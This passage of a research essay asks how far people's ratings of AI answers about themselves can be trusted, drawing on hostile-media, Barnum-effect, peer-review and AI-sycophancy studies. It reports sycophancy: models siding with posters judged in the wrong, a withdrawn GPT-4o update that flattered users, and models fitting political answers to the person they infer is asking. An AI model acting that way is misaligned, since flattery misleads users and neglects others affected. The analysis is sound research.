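Corrie's complaint about the tone of an answer resembles a complaint about biased news. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students six television news segments, 36 minutes in all, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Sixty-eight described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

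| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the coverage | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel seen as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel seen as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each camp thought the same broadcasts favoured the other side. Researchers have since found this "hostile media effect" in many other settings.

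Vallone and his co-authors identify two causes. Partisans apply different standards, so an account that gives both sides equal time looks unfair to someone who thinks one side is mostly to blame. They also perceive or remember different content, as the percentages of favourable references suggest. When the researchers adjusted for the content each viewer reported, the two sides still disagreed about fairness, so differences in perception can't fully explain the disagreement.

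In both camps, students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their own side. They may have noticed real omissions that others missed, and that ability is the reason for asking the people an AI describes to check its outputs. They may also have seen more bias because they cared more. Self-rated knowledge and emotional involvement were so closely correlated (0.74) that the study couldn't fully separate their effects, although knowledge was the better predictor of perceived bias.

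Complaints from both sides don't show that the coverage was balanced. The study had no independent measure of fairness. The neutral students' average was closer to the pro-Israeli view, but the better-informed neutrals were about midway between the camps. Similarly, an AI developer that receives angry letters about one answer from both Corrie and Corrie's competitor can't infer that the answer was fair. The letters show that both firms care about the answer, and one of them may be right.

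The effect also depends on people feeling strongly about the subject. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, when few people still felt strongly about the contest, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. A firm may therefore judge a dull answer about its product range fairly but an answer about a recall unfairly, and the same could happen when partisans rate AI answers about politics.

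### What people know about themselves

People can also misjudge descriptions of themselves when they have no opponent and nothing obvious to win. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in his introductory class the same personality description and presented it as an individual result. He had taken most of it from an astrology book sold at newsstands. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reports that the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, and that only five gave it less than 4.

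The students weren't necessarily wrong. Forer (1949) points out in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* that some descriptions apply to everyone, just as every vertebrate has two eyes. The mistake is to treat agreement with such a description as evidence that the test behind it works. Corrie might give full marks to an AI answer that calls it "committed to quality, though it has faced occasional criticism", and so might each of its competitors if the answer were about them. Using subjects' accuracy ratings could therefore reward a developer for making answers vague. One check is to give firms descriptions written about other firms, without telling them so, and see whether they rate these as highly as their own.

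People also tend to accept positive statements about themselves and reject negative ones, according to DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes*. Measuring this favouritism properly requires knowing which statements are true, and a researcher usually can't tell when the statements are as vague as Forer's.

Vazire's research on personality compares what people and their friends believe about a person with outside evidence. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge themselves better on traits that others can't easily observe, such as anxiety, while others judge them better on traits that are clearly good or bad to have, such as intelligence. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that friends gave generous ratings on traits like intelligence and beauty, often more generous than the people gave themselves,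 but still rated the smartest and most beautiful people higher than the rest. Self-ratings on these traits had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

That pattern makes self-interest hard to correct for. If every firm overstated its service by 10 points, a developer could subtract 10, at least until the firms noticed. If some overstate it by 30 and others understate it by 20, no single correction works. Friends' ratings are too high but still put people in roughly the right order, so they are more useful for comparisons.

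People's views of their own personalities are still largely accurate, according to Vazire and Carlson, with blind spots that come partly from missing information and partly from motives. Summing up several papers, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them. If an assistant says someone is secretly anxious about flying, that person is the one to ask, but their colleagues are probably a better source on whether they are a brilliant manager. A firm has no personality in the psychologists' sense, so applying this to Corrie is a guess, but its staff probably know more about how a complaint was handled than about how their service compares with a competitor's.

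### Checking a plain fact

None of these experiments asked people to check a factual statement, such as Corrie's founding year, against a record. Participants predicted a court's decision, valued a company, judged fairness or assessed personality, and all of these tasks leave room for a stake to influence the answer. A register entry that lists 2009 leaves very little room, so the bias is probably much smaller there, though this is an inference.

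Some older research comes closer to factual checking, and it illustrates that even a factual question needs a record both sides accept. Babcock and her co-authors recount a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted each team's infractions. Opponents of a team counted more than its supporters did. To count infractions, someone first has to decide what is an infraction. Vallone and his co-authors had a similar difficulty with a 16-question quiz about the conflict that they gave their viewers. Disputes over the facts made the answers hard to score, so they used the students' own ratings of their knowledge instead.

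In the experiments with assigned roles, everybody also read the same file, so nobody had the privileged knowledge that makes the real subject of a claim useful as an evaluator. The results therefore can't show whether Corrie's knowledge outweighs its bias. Participants didn't choose which claims to look up, either. Corrie's staff could be accurate about every date they check, but their stake could still lead them to check only the unflattering ones.

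A better test would give participants 100 statements about an unfamiliar firm and the records needed to check them. Ten statements would be false, and five of those would flatter the firm. The experimenters would promise a random half of the participants a bonus if the firm came out well, and would pay some participants in each half for every error they found. If the bonus made people miss more flattering errors, and paying per error removed that effect, the cause would be a choice about what to report or where to look. If people opened the right record and still called the false statement true, the stake would have changed how they read a plain fact.

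## Human feedback: people rating AI answers about their own conduct, side or group

When Corrie flags a statement, an adjudicator can look at the evidence before anything changes, but nobody reviews a thumbs-up this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores a model's responses to a prompt with several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. One of those signals can be thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. If users give better ratings to answers that take their side, the adjusted model will take people's side more often, including with people who never rated anything.

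### Who was right in a quarrel

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend is the subject of the answer. They know far more than the chatbot about what happened, and they usually want to hear that they were right. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how common sycophancy is and how people rate it.

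Between March and August 2025, researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with people, all included in the journal version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as the opposite for the others. The table shows the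 effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with a human or an AI named as the author (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People who had discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot also trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group described the critical chatbot that way. This suggests their bias was sincere, like that of the negotiators' agents who couldn't estimate how much their role had influenced them. Participants rated replies higher when told a human had written them, but flattery affected their judgement about as much either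 way.

The experiment with real conflicts is the closest to everyday use, but its ratings are harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been right. The critical chatbot condemned every participant, presumably including some who had behaved well and had good reason to give it a low rating. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict serves as a rough reference standard, and participants preferred the reply that contradicted it, but they had no real stake. Despite these limitations, bias is still the most likely explanation for the overall pattern.

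The study also had no neutral reply for comparison, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not whether they prefer support to a balanced answer. The choice between support and balance is closer to the one a developer has to make.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. That person would probably have noticed the omission, but they never see the chat and cannot rate the reply.

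### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Even a 9% difference in rated quality can add up, because training repeatedly favours the answers that score higher. The effect depends on how much weight users' ratings get. Suppose a developer combines scores from expert graders and users. A candid answer gets 8 from the graders and 5 from the user it criticises, while a flattering answer gets 7 from both. If users' scores count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 7.0. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.8, as it does at any weight above a third.

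OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging their anger. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, although a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

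Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users and released the update. Users' approval had therefore helped both to train the update and to get it released, so a bias in their ratings could do harm at both stages.

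It is unclear how much of the harm came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no figures, and the same update changed how the model used memory and fresh data. The company also does not separate ratings of personal advice from ratings of other answers, such as computer code, where users have less of a stake in being told they are right.

In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when the results of bad advice have had time to appear. But a user who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may be just as reluctant a year later to conclude that the advice was bad.

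### Political slant

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge how AI models answer political questions. The raters had a political side, but the answers weren't about them personally. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the researchers put 30 questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people then rated the answers for slant. They compared models head to head without knowing which model had written which answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They made 180,126 evaluations in total, about 18 per person.

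On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Across all respondents, OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

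In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later run on models released by late summer 2025. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now scored as the most left-leaning model. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did in every model. Hall writes that even Democrats found almost all models biased to the left, but his breakdown by party shows Democrats seeing a left slant in only three of five major models.

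Agreement between the parties matters because their stakes pull in opposite directions. If the hostile media effect applies here, Republicans will overstate a left slant and Democrats will understate it. Write x for the slant that a reader with no side would see, counting left as positive. Then

Republicans' rating = x + r and Democrats' rating = x − d,

where r and d are the two biases and neither is negative. The value of x must lie between the two ratings. If Republicans put an answer 5 points left of neutral and Democrats put it 1 point left, x is somewhere from 1 to 5, and the answer leans left even if nobody knows how biased either group is. In the Beirut experiment, by contrast, the two camps' averages fell on opposite sides of the fair midpoint, so the same reasoning can't even settle the direction.

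A comparable result for Corrie would be an employee and a competitor both reporting that an answer is too favorable to the firm. The employee's report would be stronger evidence than the competitor's, because it goes against the employer's interest.

The argument depends on Democrats misjudging answers in the direction the hostile media effect predicts. Some may instead have recognised their own views in an answer and readily called it Democratic, in which case d is negative and their rating no longer sets a lower limit. Republicans' higher ratings for every model don't rule this out, because they only show that r + d is positive. Both parties could also share a mistake. Hiding the models' names removed one source of error, since people who knew an answer came from Musk's company might have expected it to lean right. But if respondents knew they were reading AI answers and believed that AI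 is generally left-wing, hiding the names wouldn't have removed that belief.

Republicans, Democrats and independents also agreed about quality, all giving their best ratings to answers scored as unslanted. Republicans and Democrats did each rate answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other groups did. People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so better evidence comes from an experiment Harrison describes, in which the researchers told models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found these answers less biased and of higher quality.

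This seems to conflict with the results on personal quarrels, where people preferred the answer that took their side. One difference is that Westwood and his co-authors offered a neutral answer and Cheng and her co-authors didn't. Another is that people have more at stake in a personal quarrel, where they might have to apologise if they accept the other side's case, than in a policy argument such as the one over school vouchers.

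Westwood and his co-authors also left out leading questions, so their ratings are little evidence of how models answer once a user has revealed a side. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) studies audits that give models a fixed political questionnaire. Such audits usually place leading models on the left, and the paper links this to models adapting their answers to the person they infer is asking. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a slant rating describes an answer written for one kind of questioner. A committed Republican might get a different answer from the same model and consider it fair.

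### Members of a group judging text about it

Disabled people, non-binary people and speakers of a dialect often know things about their group that others don't, and they have an interest in how AI systems describe or treat it. In an early example from AI research, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), native speakers of ten varieties of English rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies to messages in their own variety. Earlier work had mostly relied on automatic scores. Native speakers can tell whether a reply misunderstood the message, which is close to a matter of fact, but their sympathies could influence their judgement of whether it was condescending.

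One worry about using group members as raters is that they will object to everything. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected relevant data in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate social media comments for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people, on a ten-point scale. The comments came from a set of 175 that were ableist and 25 that were not.

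| Average rating | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 |

Disabled raters gave higher scores to the ableist comments but not to the others. If they were just quicker to take offence in general, they should have scored both kinds of comment higher, so their higher scores seem to reflect knowledge more than bias.

This evidence isn't conclusive because of how the researchers chose the comments. They found many of the ableist ones by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about ableism, so the labels partly came from the group whose judgement was being tested. The other comments were easy cases, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic or a remark by someone whose heart condition prevents them from wearing a mask. An oversensitive rater would be more likely to misjudge harmless comments that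 were borderline, and the set had few of those, if any.

The raters' explanations are more persuasive than the averages because outsiders can check some of them. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have partial sight, and that headaches don't depend on vision alone. Claude's explanation of the same comment was so general that it would have applied to almost any disability.

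Disabled participants were sometimes more lenient than the AI models. One comment explained that a word was a slur against people with dwarfism. Claude rated the comment 6.6 for ableism and Llama rated it 6.0, apparently because it contained the word, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. Another comment was a prayer that God would take away someone's wheelchair. Gemini described it as extremely malicious, but a disabled participant thought that people who write such things probably don't realise why someone might need a wheelchair permanently. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the examples suggest that a stake in the subject doesn't always make people harsher.

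Group members also disagree with one another. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write short stories about characters with seven kinds of disability. For each story, 15 to 18 people with that disability marked the sentences they considered ableist. All of them had a degree and some training in disability or diversity issues. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual and learning disabilities.

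In one story, a blind character called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of participants thought the sentence ableist because it treats an everyday task as an achievement. The other two thirds did not, although all the participants had the same disability and the same definition of ableism to refer to.

When opinion is this divided, the result can depend more on how judgements are combined than on the judgements themselves. Smith and her co-authors kept any phrase that at least two people had marked for similar reasons. If each of 15 readers has a one-in-three chance of marking the coffee sentence, there is a 98% chance that at least two will mark it, but only a 9% chance that a majority will. A developer could therefore use the same readers to report either that the disabled community objects to the sentence or that it doesn't. A developer that asks a single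 representative would get an objection one time in three.

Raters can know the subject well and still disagree, because people with the same diagnosis have different lives. Someone who has often been praised for making coffee may notice something in the sentence that others don't. The raters could also share a bias despite their low agreement. Kappa measures whether people mark the same sentences after allowing for how many they mark overall, so it could miss a tendency across the whole group to mark too many.

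In the second half of the study, just over 100 other disabled people compared two sets of comments on the stories. The researchers compiled one set from the first group's answers, drafting it with GPT-4o and then editing it by hand. GPT-4o wrote the other set unaided. Participants believed that both sets came from an AI. They agreed with the two sets about equally, 72% of the time on average, but 43.9% preferred the AI's set overall, 23.4% preferred the set from their own community, and the rest had no preference.

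So the raters weren't simply loyal to their group, though they had little opportunity to be, because the sources were hidden. Smith and her co-authors attribute the preference largely to style, since the AI's comments were more consistent and easier to skim. In six of the seven groups, participants rated the human set slightly higher for identifying ableist phrases. That set also included points an outsider might easily miss, such as the objection that "a talented software engineer with autism" is not the wording the community prefers.

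The 72% is surprisingly high, given how little the first group agreed among themselves. Participants in the second half saw phrases that somebody had already marked and explained, and agreeing with a reasonable explanation is easier than finding the same fault unprompted. Group members asked to adjudicate flags from their own group may therefore confirm most of what they see. Participants also rated only the marked sentences, so their answers don't show what both sets missed.

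Comparing how insiders and outsiders judge the same text can help separate what it contains from how much that matters. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about stories that ChatGPT had written in February 2024 about men, women, non-binary people and a "person" of unspecified gender. They were ordinary stories about buying a car or going to college. Non-binary and transgender participants found the non-binary stories condescending, and one objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Men and women noticed the same emphasis. One man remarked that his story was more about being non-binary than about the car. But two of the eight men saw nothing wrong, and some women felt unqualified to judge because they weren't non-binary.

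The groups mostly agreed about what was in the stories but differed over how much harm it did. Gaba and her co-authors also counted what the stories contained. They generated 40 for each kind of character and found misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender) listed as a challenge 13 times in the non-binary set. The word "resilience" appeared 27 times in the stories about women and 21 times in those about non-binary characters. Such counts can correct the impression, which a reader might form from one or two stories, that ChatGPT reserves the word for non-binary characters.

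### Ratings with nothing to check them against

A rating without a reference standard still records how somebody reacted, and sometimes that is what a developer wants to know. A fair sample of blind readers can show whether blind readers find a story patronising, including where they disagree. Problems arise when a developer treats the same ratings as a measure of accuracy or good advice.

Comparing a rater's scores for two answers can remove some of the bias. If each score is the answer's merit plus a bias, and the bias is the same for both answers, subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference in merit. This works when both answers treat the rater equally well, but not when only one flatters the rater, because the bias then affects only that answer's score. For example, subtraction wouldn't remove the bias when authors rate a kind and a harsh AI review of their own paper.

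For quarrels, a developer could measure the bias by showing the same answer to both people involved. If the friend it favors rates it 8 and the other rates it 4, the gap reflects what each of them knows and wants, since both read the same text. To isolate the effect of having a stake, the developer could give strangers a full account of the quarrel and randomly assign each of them a side, as the researchers did with the Texas lawsuit. The gap between the two sides' ratings would then come from the stake alone, and the developer wouldn't need to know who had been right.

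Such methods can't establish whether an answer is true. Hall makes this point about slant ratings in *AI's Political Architecture*, using an answer from Google's Gemini in February 2024. A user asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. The neutral answers that respondents liked in the 2025 experiment often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". That language may be appropriate for the death penalty, where people can accept the same facts and still disagree about values. But a model trained only on slant ratings could learn to use it for settled facts too.

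## Peer review: authors judging reviews of their own papers

A paper's author knows the work better than any reviewer does but also wants it accepted. A paper usually also has several expert readers with no stake in it, and researchers can compare the author's opinion of a review with those readers' opinions. Since 2025, AI systems have written some of the reviews.

### Marks for a rejection

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) collected 24,638 evaluations of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The 7,740 volunteers included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers. The rest were reviewers of the same papers, meta-reviewers who oversaw those reviewers, and experts who had not handled the papers. Everyone rated the quality of a review from 1 to 7. They also rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that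 it showed an understanding of the paper, covered the required aspects, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback.

Authors gave higher marks to reviews that liked their papers, whereas the other groups' marks had no strong trend in either direction. That pattern could still have an innocent explanation, because the reviews that recommended rejection might have been worse. Goldberg and his co-authors therefore looked for pairs of reviews that met three conditions:

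- The same author had rated both reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection.
- The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter.
- At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average marks for the two were within a point of each other.

In the 418 pairs, authors scored the rejection an average of 1.41 points lower than the favourable review. With ties split evenly, they preferred the favourable review 82% of the time.

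The same author scores both reviews in a pair, so it doesn't matter if some authors are more generous than others. The pairs are also matched on other readers' scores, so the two reviews are of roughly equal quality. If the other readers give both reviews a 5 but the author gives one a 6 and the other a 4, the difference comes from something the author knows or feels that the other readers don't.

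The difference could reflect something the author knows. Nobody assigned the verdicts at random, so this part of the study is observational. A reviewer who misreads a paper may be more likely to reject it, and the author would notice the misreading when others might not. Matching can't correct for this, because it relies on the marks of people who missed the error.

The separate criteria help distinguish authors' knowledge from their bias. The coverage criterion asked whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses, which anyone can check by reading the review. Authors still marked rejections 0.97 points lower on coverage, almost as large a gap as the 1.12 points on understanding, where their privileged knowledge should help most. An author who is angry about a real misreading might mark the whole review down, so some of these gaps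 may have originated in knowledge. But bias is the more natural explanation for most of them. The bias was probably sincere, since the ratings had no effect on reviewers or paper decisions.

An author's overall rating of a hostile review is weak evidence about the review. A specific complaint from the author is much more useful. If a reviewer objects that a paper never tests its method on large datasets and the author points to the page where it does, an editor can read that page and settle the matter without relying on the author's opinion of the review.

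### Other evaluators' mistakes

The same paper contains a randomised trial, but it tested the length of reviews, not their verdicts. The researchers took ten reviews averaging 268 words and padded them to an average of 755, for example by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary. They randomly assigned each of 458 outside experts to evaluate either the original or the padded version of one review. The experts gave the padded versions an average score of 4.29 and the originals 3.73.

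| | Authors: favourable review minus rejection | Outside experts: padded review minus original |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (seven-point scale) | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Understanding (five-point scale) | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Substantiation | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Constructiveness | 1.15 | 0.37 |

The columns come from different study designs, so the comparison is rough. Still, people with no stake gave higher scores for text that added nothing, and on coverage this effect was nearly as large as the authors' preference for favorable reviews.

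Evaluators also disagreed with one another. When two people, whether authors or not, rated the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, excluding ties. Random guessing would produce 50%. The marks used for matching are therefore a noisy reference standard, particularly when a review has only two marks.

Authors differ more in general harshness than the other groups do, according to a statistical model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to the ratings, so an editor can't simply add 1.4 points to every author's rating of a rejection. The model leaves out verdicts, so an author who received three rejections may look harsh in general, but some of the variation is probably real.

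Replacing the author with an outsider helps only if the author has no control over who the outsider is. Some researchers have formed "collusion rings", whose members try to get assigned to review one another's papers and then praise them. A journal that lets authors suggest reviewers faces a milder version of this risk, as would an AI developer that let Corrie nominate the industry expert who decides on its flags.

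### AI reviews at AAAI-26

Goldberg and his co-authors warn that when authors rate AI reviews of their own papers, the review's verdict and length can both distort the ratings. Both problems arose at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers in late 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which took OpenAI's GPT-5 through several stages of checking. It also describes a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses.

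| Respondents | About AI reviews | About human reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 | 3,075 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 | 2,184 |
| Senior reviewers | 117 | 433 | 550 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 | 25 |

Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and thoroughness (by 0.48). They did worse on the other three, because respondents thought they overemphasized minor issues more, contained more technical errors of their own and gave more wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

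The combined figures for all respondents are hard to interpret because committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If both groups thought AI and human reviews equally good, but authors scored every review one point lower than committee members did, the combined averages would still put AI reviews 0.37 points ahead. Biswas and his co-authors also compared AI and human reviews separately within each group, which avoids this problem.

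### A review without a verdict

The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, whereas every human reviewer took a position on the paper. If authors at AAAI react to verdicts as authors at NeurIPS did, the lack of a verdict helped the AI reviews when compared with human reviews that recommended rejection and hurt them when compared with those that recommended acceptance.

The net effect depends on whether rejection hurts a review's rating more than acceptance helps it. On coverage, the NeurIPS criterion closest to thoroughness, the gap was about one point on a scale of the same length. Suppose that 70% of human reviews recommended rejection and that AI and human reviews were equally thorough.

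| Effect of a verdict, compared with none | Apparent lead of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Rejection costs 1 point, acceptance adds nothing | 0.7 |
| Rejection costs half a point, acceptance adds half a point | 0.2 |
| Rejection costs nothing, acceptance adds 1 point | −0.3 |

The missing verdict could therefore explain all or none of a lead like the reported 0.48. The NeurIPS pairs can't show which, because every review in them had a verdict.

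Committee members were not rating reviews of their own papers, so we would expect them to prefer AI reviews less strongly, as they did, if verdicts influenced the authors. But the two groups also use reviews differently. In written comments, the most common praise was that AI reviews turned criticism into practical suggestions for revision, which are more useful to an author than to someone deciding whether to accept the paper. Committee members may also have had a personal stake, because the AI was doing their job.

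Length could have raised the AI reviews' marks in both groups. The experts in the padding trial gave longer reviews better marks for coverage. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but people can be annoyed by a long review and still call it thorough.

Biswas and colleagues also split the authors' thoroughness ratings by whether the conference accepted the paper. Authors in both groups considered the AI reviews more thorough, so anger over a rejected paper can't be the whole explanation. But an accepted paper may also have had a hostile reviewer, and its authors received the survey before they knew the final decision. Comparing the AI reviews only with human reviews that recommended acceptance would be more informative. If authors still preferred the AI reviews, the lack of a verdict in those reviews couldn't be the reason.

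The authors' ratings also varied more for human reviews than for AI reviews. Human reviewers may vary more in quality than one AI system does, or authors may have rated human reviews according to how favorable their verdicts were.

### Planted errors

Biswas and his co-authors also tested whether the system could find known errors. An AI model planted 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers, one error per copy. Another model then judged whether the system's review of each copy identified the error. The system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt.

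Authors and committee members rated AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. The test with planted errors can't confirm this, because no human reviewers read the altered papers. It also measures only recall, so a review that caught the planted error and made ten mistaken criticisms would count as a success.

Authors can help identify those mistaken criticisms. In the survey, AI reviewers sometimes misread equations and tables, and an author can spot that immediately and point to the equation. Authors are less likely to volunteer a serious flaw that the review missed.

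The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance badly. The test seems to show the same weakness, since the AI caught errors about significance least often, at 45%. But when two people inspected a sample of the planted errors, they both considered only three of the seven significance errors worth mentioning in a review, so the AI may have been right to ignore some of the others.

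Planting errors in papers could also show what influences authors' ratings of reviews. Goldberg and his co-authors mention a 1998 study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and their ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer had found. Researchers could adapt this for authors by planting errors in their papers, with their agreement, and randomly attaching a favourable or unfavourable verdict to each review. If the authors' ratings followed the verdict more closely than the number of errors caught, the ratings would be a poor measure of review quality.

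Authors have more reason to welcome criticism before anyone else sees the paper, because they can still fix errors. Their interests and their readers' therefore mostly coincide. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *ICML Experimental Program using Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that 94% of participants in a pilot at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, found AI feedback on their drafts helpful. However, the figure measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, and comes partly from researchers at Google, which supplied the tool for a similar programme at ICML.

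### Authors ranking their own papers

Authors' knowledge is easier to use when they are asked about their own papers rather than their critics. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked authors with several submissions to ICML, another leading machine learning conference, to rank their own submissions by quality before any reviews arrived. 1,342 authors provided rankings, covering 2,592 papers. The researchers then adjusted the reviewers' scores to fit the rankings using the Isotonic Mechanism, described earlier, which averages scores when they contradict the author's order.

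To test the adjusted scores, they drew one reviewer's score per paper at random, adjusted it, and compared it with the average of that paper's remaining scores. The adjustment cut the mean squared error by 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. Because the test used other reviewers' scores as the standard, it measures how well rankings help to predict those scores, not the papers' merit.

Some of that reduction may have nothing to do with what authors know, because averaging noisy scores removes noise regardless of why they are averaged. For example, if an author has two equally good papers, ranking them by coin flip could still reduce noise by causing their scores to be averaged.

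1. Half the time, the coin contradicts the reviewers' order, and the method averages the two scores.
2. Averaging two independent scores halves the expected squared error.
3. Over many coin flips, the error therefore falls by a quarter.

With three reviews per paper, the ICML test would show this as a reduction of about 17%, because the scores it compares against are also noisy. Real papers differ in quality, so ranking them by coin flip would help less and ranking them correctly would help more. Still, randomly shuffled rankings would be a fairer benchmark than unadjusted scores.

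Other results suggest that the rankings do contain information. Before authors had replied to their reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 out of 10 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50, a small difference but far too consistent to be chance. Of the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores, 32 were among the 81 that the conference had chosen for talks, compared with 31 when the researchers used unadjusted scores. The number fell to 26 when they reversed a fifth of the rankings. Conferences rely on unadjusted scores when they choose talks, which favors those scores in this comparison, but the drop caused by false rankings is still a reason for caution.

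Authors also tend to overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance, as Rastogi and others found when they asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to estimate them, in work cited by Su and colleagues. This matters less for rankings, because an author who overrates every paper equally will still put them in the right order. But the ICML authors thought, on average, that there was a 37% chance that their bottom-ranked paper would score at least as well as their top-ranked one, and this happened to 42% of them.

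Co-authors, who should all have inside knowledge of a joint paper, often disagree about its merits. Goldberg and colleagues report that, in the work by Rastogi and others, co-authors of several joint papers disagreed about the papers' relative contribution 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the outcome of peer review (34%). People within a firm could also disagree, so a developer that asks Corrie for its view may get a different answer from the sales department than from the engineers.

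### Citations

Later citations provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the ranked papers. The table compares each author's best and worst papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

| Average citations | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
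| Accepted papers, by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted papers, by review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers, by author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected papers, by review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

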